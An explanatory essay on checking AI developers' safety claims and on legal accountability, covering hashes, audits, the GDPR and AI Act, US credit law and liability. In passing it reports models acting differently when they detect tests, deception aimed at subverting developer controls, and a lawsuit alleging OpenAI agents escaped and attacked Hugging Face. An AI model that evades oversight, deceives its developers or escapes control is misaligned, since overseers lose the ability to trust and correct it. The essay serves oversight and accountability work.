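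*Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) proposes that developers publish a hash for each model version they deploy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. The tests behind a system card would run in an enclave that records the hash, the inputs and the complete transcripts. The developer would also deposit the model with a third party and reveal it later, for example once public models had overtaken it on every relevant risk. Anyone could then confirm the hash and rerun the tests. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show that the model with a given hash produced a particular output, without revealing the weights.

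Publishing a hash alone doesn't prove that the developer's servers are running that version. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models. If two versions would answer 2% of prompts differently and each always gave the same answer to the same prompt, 149 random prompts would have a 95% chance of revealing a switch. Real models' answers vary, so auditors would need more prompts and would have to compare how often each answer appears. Matching outputs also wouldn't rule out changes to the model's instructions or filters, which can affect users as much as the weights do.

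### Fixing the method in advance

Committing to a method before seeing the results makes it harder for a developer to select favourable ones. Suppose a model's internals show evidence of deception in 10% of its transcripts. A developer that picks its own examples can easily publish five without any such evidence. An auditor who draws 29 transcripts at random has a 95% chance of including at least one with such evidence, although the tool might still miss it.

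Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Anthropic claimed, for example, that Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested was not hiding important problems. Before testing this claim, Anthropic and an auditor could agree on the model version, the evaluations, the steering strength and how large a rise in misbehaviour would refute it. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to set the criteria themselves, because a company could otherwise choose a threshold it expected to meet.

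A fixed plan also prevents investigators from following unexpected leads. Anthropic's researchers were exploring without a fixed plan when they found the mistranslated training examples behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. A list of tests drawn up in advance would probably not have included one for this fault. Auditors could allow time for both kinds of work and report the results separately, so readers can tell which findings came from the agreed plan.

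## What law and accountability require

METR and other outside evaluators mostly see what developers agree to show them. Legislators can require disclosure instead, and the European Union and several American states have started to do so. Most of the new rules require reasons, documents or test results. Some authorities can now demand access to a model's internals, but no major law in force expressly requires a developer to study them.

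### The right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. The leading case on this phrase is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which seemed to contradict the refusal.

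An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the agency disclosed nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, another court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check all this.

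The Court of Justice held instead that the agency had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

The company can produce an explanation of that last kind without looking inside the model, by changing the data and running the model again. But the ruling includes the word "actually", so an account that sounds reasonable but misdescribes the computation would presumably not satisfy it. This makes something close to faithfulness a legal requirement.

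The Court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the individual may see. A judge may therefore examine a formula that the applicant never sees. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first.

### The AI Act and its dates

Two articles of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, add to this right, though neither mentions weights or activations. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say, which the GDPR right generally doesn't.

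The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and essential services will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Credit scoring is in the first group, so Article 13 will not affect lenders until December 2027.

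It is less clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The article is not in the postponed chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so the article appears to apply already. But the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk yet. Applicants can rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

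Under the Act, national regulators will be able to see the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted tests and documents or found them insufficient. Source code is of limited use for judging a neural network, because what the model has learned is in its weights.

### Compulsory access to general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, go much further. Enforcement of these rules began on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, although models already on the market a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can demand when it evaluates such a model, including the weights, the source code and the means to examine and alter the system's state while evaluators are using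 the model. These powers would cover probing, patching and steering.

The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also have the developer turn off logging, so that the company doesn't learn what the evaluators tried. These terms are stronger than any that outside evaluators are known to have negotiated. However, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission doesn't have to inspect the model's internals.

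The Commission may also struggle to find suitable experts. It can appoint independent ones, but it must consider any contracts they have had with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which have some of the most relevant experience, all have recent agreements with OpenAI.

Developers must evaluate their most capable models with tools that reflect "the state of the art". Today a developer can plausibly meet this duty with behavioural tests. If internal inspection became reliable enough to be standard practice, the duty might come to include it without any change to the law.

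A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some details. Developers that sign it agree to give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where available. There is an exception for models no riskier than ones already assessed. The access is mostly grey-box, and whether evaluators also get activations depends on what counts as adequate for the evaluation.

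The 2026 amendments extend the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to products such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Office may order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*). Cuatrecasas notes that the Office's exclusive competence does not extend to systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules, so other authorities would normally supervise a bank's loan model.

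### American notices and state laws

An American lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason.

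The newer state laws apply to developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report incidents. Developers can comply with both laws using behavioural tests alone.

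One part of SB 53, its definition of a critical safety incident, does concern what happens inside a model. The definition includes a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer may have to judge quickly whether a model deceived it or was confused. Anthropic took until September to correct its July account of what Claude had believed, and its activation evidence was still inconclusive.

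In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will be annual, starting in 2028. How much they reveal will depend on the auditors' access. An auditor who sees only documents can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but not whether a probe's reported accuracy is right.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a graduate. Its model awards points for income, payment history and the default rate at the applicant's school, and approves anyone with at least 90 points.

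| Factor | This applicant | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Payment history | 25 | 42 | 35 |
| School default rate | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 107 |

The commentary on Regulation B lets the lender identify the main reasons by comparing the applicant with either those who narrowly passed or all applicants. In the first comparison, the applicant's largest shortfall is 17 points, on payment history. In the second, it is 20 points, on income. Both answers describe the model accurately, but the applicant would draw different conclusions from them.

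The applicant wants to know what to change. Suppose income can earn at most 45 points, so that even a very high salary would bring the total to only 85, although income is the main reason on the second comparison. A better payment history, worth 55 points instead of 25, would be just enough. Telling the applicant how such changes would affect the result, which the Court of Justice suggested might suffice, is more useful here than ranking the factors.

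The lender could produce the same statement for a neural network by rerunning the network with altered data. The lender could not safely derive the statement from a SHAP score, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a score may not reveal whether a higher income would help the applicant. An analysis of the network's activations would tell the applicant little more than a rerun would.

A regulator is more interested in the pattern across many applicants. Suppose the lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The regulator asks the lender to replace every school's default rate with the average and run the same applications again. If the approval rates become 58% and 54%, the gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 4, which is strong evidence that the variable caused most of the gap. This test requires rerunning the system and knowing the applicants' race,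 but it doesn't require access to the system's internals.

Data on race can be harder to get than access to the model. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) argues that designers must measure any trait they want to protect in order to check for proxies, and that the law must let them collect that data. American lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants about race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

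The EU has recently made such checks easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends an existing permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias, so that it also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and companies with other AI systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and Cuatrecasas adds that the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Training a probe for race also requires such data.

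Internal analysis could contribute more if the lender used a language model to read bank statements and letters. The investigator would have no column of default rates to replace with an average, but with white-box access could remove the direction in the model's activations that a probe uses to predict race. If approvals changed, the regulator would have evidence of a proxy for race that nobody had identified. But the same direction might also carry information about income or postcode, so the investigator would need to check the result by testing the model on edited applications.

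If the applicant sues, the court has to establish what happened in their case. It needs the exact application, the version of the model that judged it, and some assurance that the lender's account is true. Doshi-Velez and Kortz observe that people usually remember enough to explain a decision later, but an AI system keeps that information only if someone designs it to. They note that courts can draw inferences against a party that should have kept the evidence.

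An expert might also offer the court an internal analysis. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges in the United States consider whether an expert's method has been tested, what its known error rate is and whether specialists accept it. A steering experiment that the other side can repeat might well meet this standard. Text from a natural language autoencoder would be less likely to meet it, because the autoencoder often confabulates. Diakopoulos similarly argues that the easier it is to attack the quality of an audit's information, the more room the audit's target has to contest the conclusions drawn from it.

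### Whether accountability needs a view inside

Doshi-Velez and Kortz make one of the best-known cases for demanding explanations from AI systems, and the explanations they want don't require examining a system's internals. They think people are entitled to an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, there is some reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would be useful. The explanation should show which factors mattered and whether changing one would have changed the outcome. Rerunning the system with different inputs can establish both, so they treat explanation as distinct from transparency, much as a person can give reasons without anyone tracing signals through neurons.

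Doshi-Velez and Kortz's argument works well for loans, where people know which factors to ask about. They concede that it is harder to apply when the relevant factors emerge only after the event, as they often do in litigation. It is harder still to apply to a chatbot that may recognise tests, because the chatbot may behave differently in the reruns than in ordinary use.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high. In a 2019 article, she argued that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with a lender's model on 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the decision for one applicant in ten, and those applicants can't tell. Rudin therefore wants organisations to use models that people can read directly, unless an opaque one is clearly more accurate.

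Rudin adds that for data with a modest number of meaningful inputs, an opaque model is often no more accurate than a readable one. In one example, a short list of rules based on age and criminal record predicted reoffending about as well as a widely used commercial tool. The argument is persuasive for the loan model. But a readable model doesn't guarantee that people will judge it well. In the apartment experiments, some people who could see a model's weights corrected its mistakes less often than those who couldn't. Rudin's argument also doesn't help with chatbots, since nobody has built a readable model with comparable abilities.

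*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that developers should design large models for inspection from the start, with separate modules and permanent records of internal states. Auditors, certifiers and insurers could then use evidence about how a model works as well as how it behaves. For example, a regulator might confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination law. The paper mostly proposes this approach rather than demonstrating it, and acknowledges that current methods do not scale to the most advanced models. It also warns of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model's internals creates false confidence in its safety.

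Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article, that disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They proposed guaranteeing instead that an organisation follows one fixed procedure for everybody. A lender could do this in four steps:

1. Before taking applications, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a code that conceals the model but prevents the lender from swapping it later.
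2. For each application, it commits to the data it used and announces the decision.
3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produces this decision from this data without revealing the model.
4. The applicant, or a court, checks the proof.

This would have helped CK. The proof would have failed if her score had not come from the same calculation as the refusal, so she could have found out without seeing the agency's formula. But a lender that penalised every applicant from certain schools in the same way would pass every check. Kroll and colleagues recognise that a consistent procedure can still be unjust, and they suggest proving further properties, such as meeting a particular definition of fairness. Each property must first be written as a formula, and nobody has one for "does not deceive its users". These proofs also still take a lot of computation for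 large models.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object to the ideal of transparency more broadly. They argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. An organisation can even hide things by disclosing too much. They recommend examining the people and institutions around a model as well as the model itself.

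Ananny and Crawford's point about understanding fits the data scientists who overlooked the odd effect of age in their own charts. Their advice to look beyond the model fits the Mythos 5 incident, where the best evidence of responsibility was in Anthropic's own records. But their criticisms apply mainly to disclosure as a substitute for power, and a Commission official with access to the weights and the authority to impose fines has both information and power.

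Critics also ask why AI systems should meet a standard that people don't. Nobody examines the brain of a bank officer who refuses a loan, and Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that people are notoriously inaccurate about the reasons for their own decisions. American law doesn't require juries to explain their verdicts, though judges must give reasons for a criminal sentence. Doshi-Velez and Kortz recommend that, for now, AI systems be required to provide an explanation whenever the law would require one from a person.

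One model may decide millions of cases, so a single fault can affect far more people than one officer's prejudice. A model can also be rerun on the same application with one detail changed, which is impossible with a person. These differences justify demanding more testing and better records from companies that use AI, but they justify inspecting a model's internals mainly where test results can't be trusted, as when the model may behave differently if it detects a test.

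### Foreseeability and the incentive not to look

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

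These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes their main point. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a company spokesman as saying that the suit singles OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If the case reaches trial, much will depend on what the company knew and when. Incident logs, emails and earlier test reports would be better evidence of this than the agents' activations. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted communications.

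An inspection report, by contrast, would record what a developer learned. Suppose a company's researchers find before release that a model represents its reckless actions as forbidden, as Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. If the model later causes harm, a claimant can cite the finding to argue that the company had a warning. California already uses OpenAI's openness this way, pointing out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to inspect its models too closely.

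Whether that is good advice depends on the liability rule. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a fault that would cause $100 million of harm. An inspection costs $1 million and, if the fault is there, finds it half the time. Fixing the fault costs $20 million. The table shows the developer's expected costs.

| The developer pays for | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from faults it knew about | $0 | $2 million |
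| Harm that a reasonable inspection would have prevented | $5 million | $2 million |
| All harm from faults | $10 million | $7 million |

Only the first rule gives a developer a reason to stay ignorant. The second resembles negligence, under which a company is liable for what it should have known, and the third resembles strict liability, under which it is liable whatever it knew. The incentive to inspect also depends on how accurate the tools are. If the inspection found only one fault in ten, the expected cost under the third rule would be $10.2 million with the inspection and $10 million without it, so even a developer that paid for all harm would skip it.

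Existing law mixes these rules. In most American negligence cases, a developer can't escape liability by failing to take reasonable precautions, but it is not yet clear that internal inspection is one of them. A developer's actual knowledge of a danger can add to its legal exposure, since it may support punitive damages or a claim that public statements were misleading. SB 53, for example, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for some that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with a worrying inspection report would find that exception harder to use.

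The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it harder for developers to escape liability through deliberate ignorance. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause injury, damage to property or loss of data. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. As inspection methods improve, this defence will therefore become weaker for every developer, including those that never use those methods. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan.

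Under Regulation B, an American credit rule, a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination can keep the results from regulators and claimants if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending in people who pose as applicants, so it excludes analyses of existing loan files. Running a probe on invented applications might qualify, but running it on past applications probably would not.

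A similar privilege for AI developers would make it safer for them to look for faults, but it would also keep the findings from the courts and regulators who are supposed to judge the developers. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting only findings that a developer promptly reports to a regulator and acts on.
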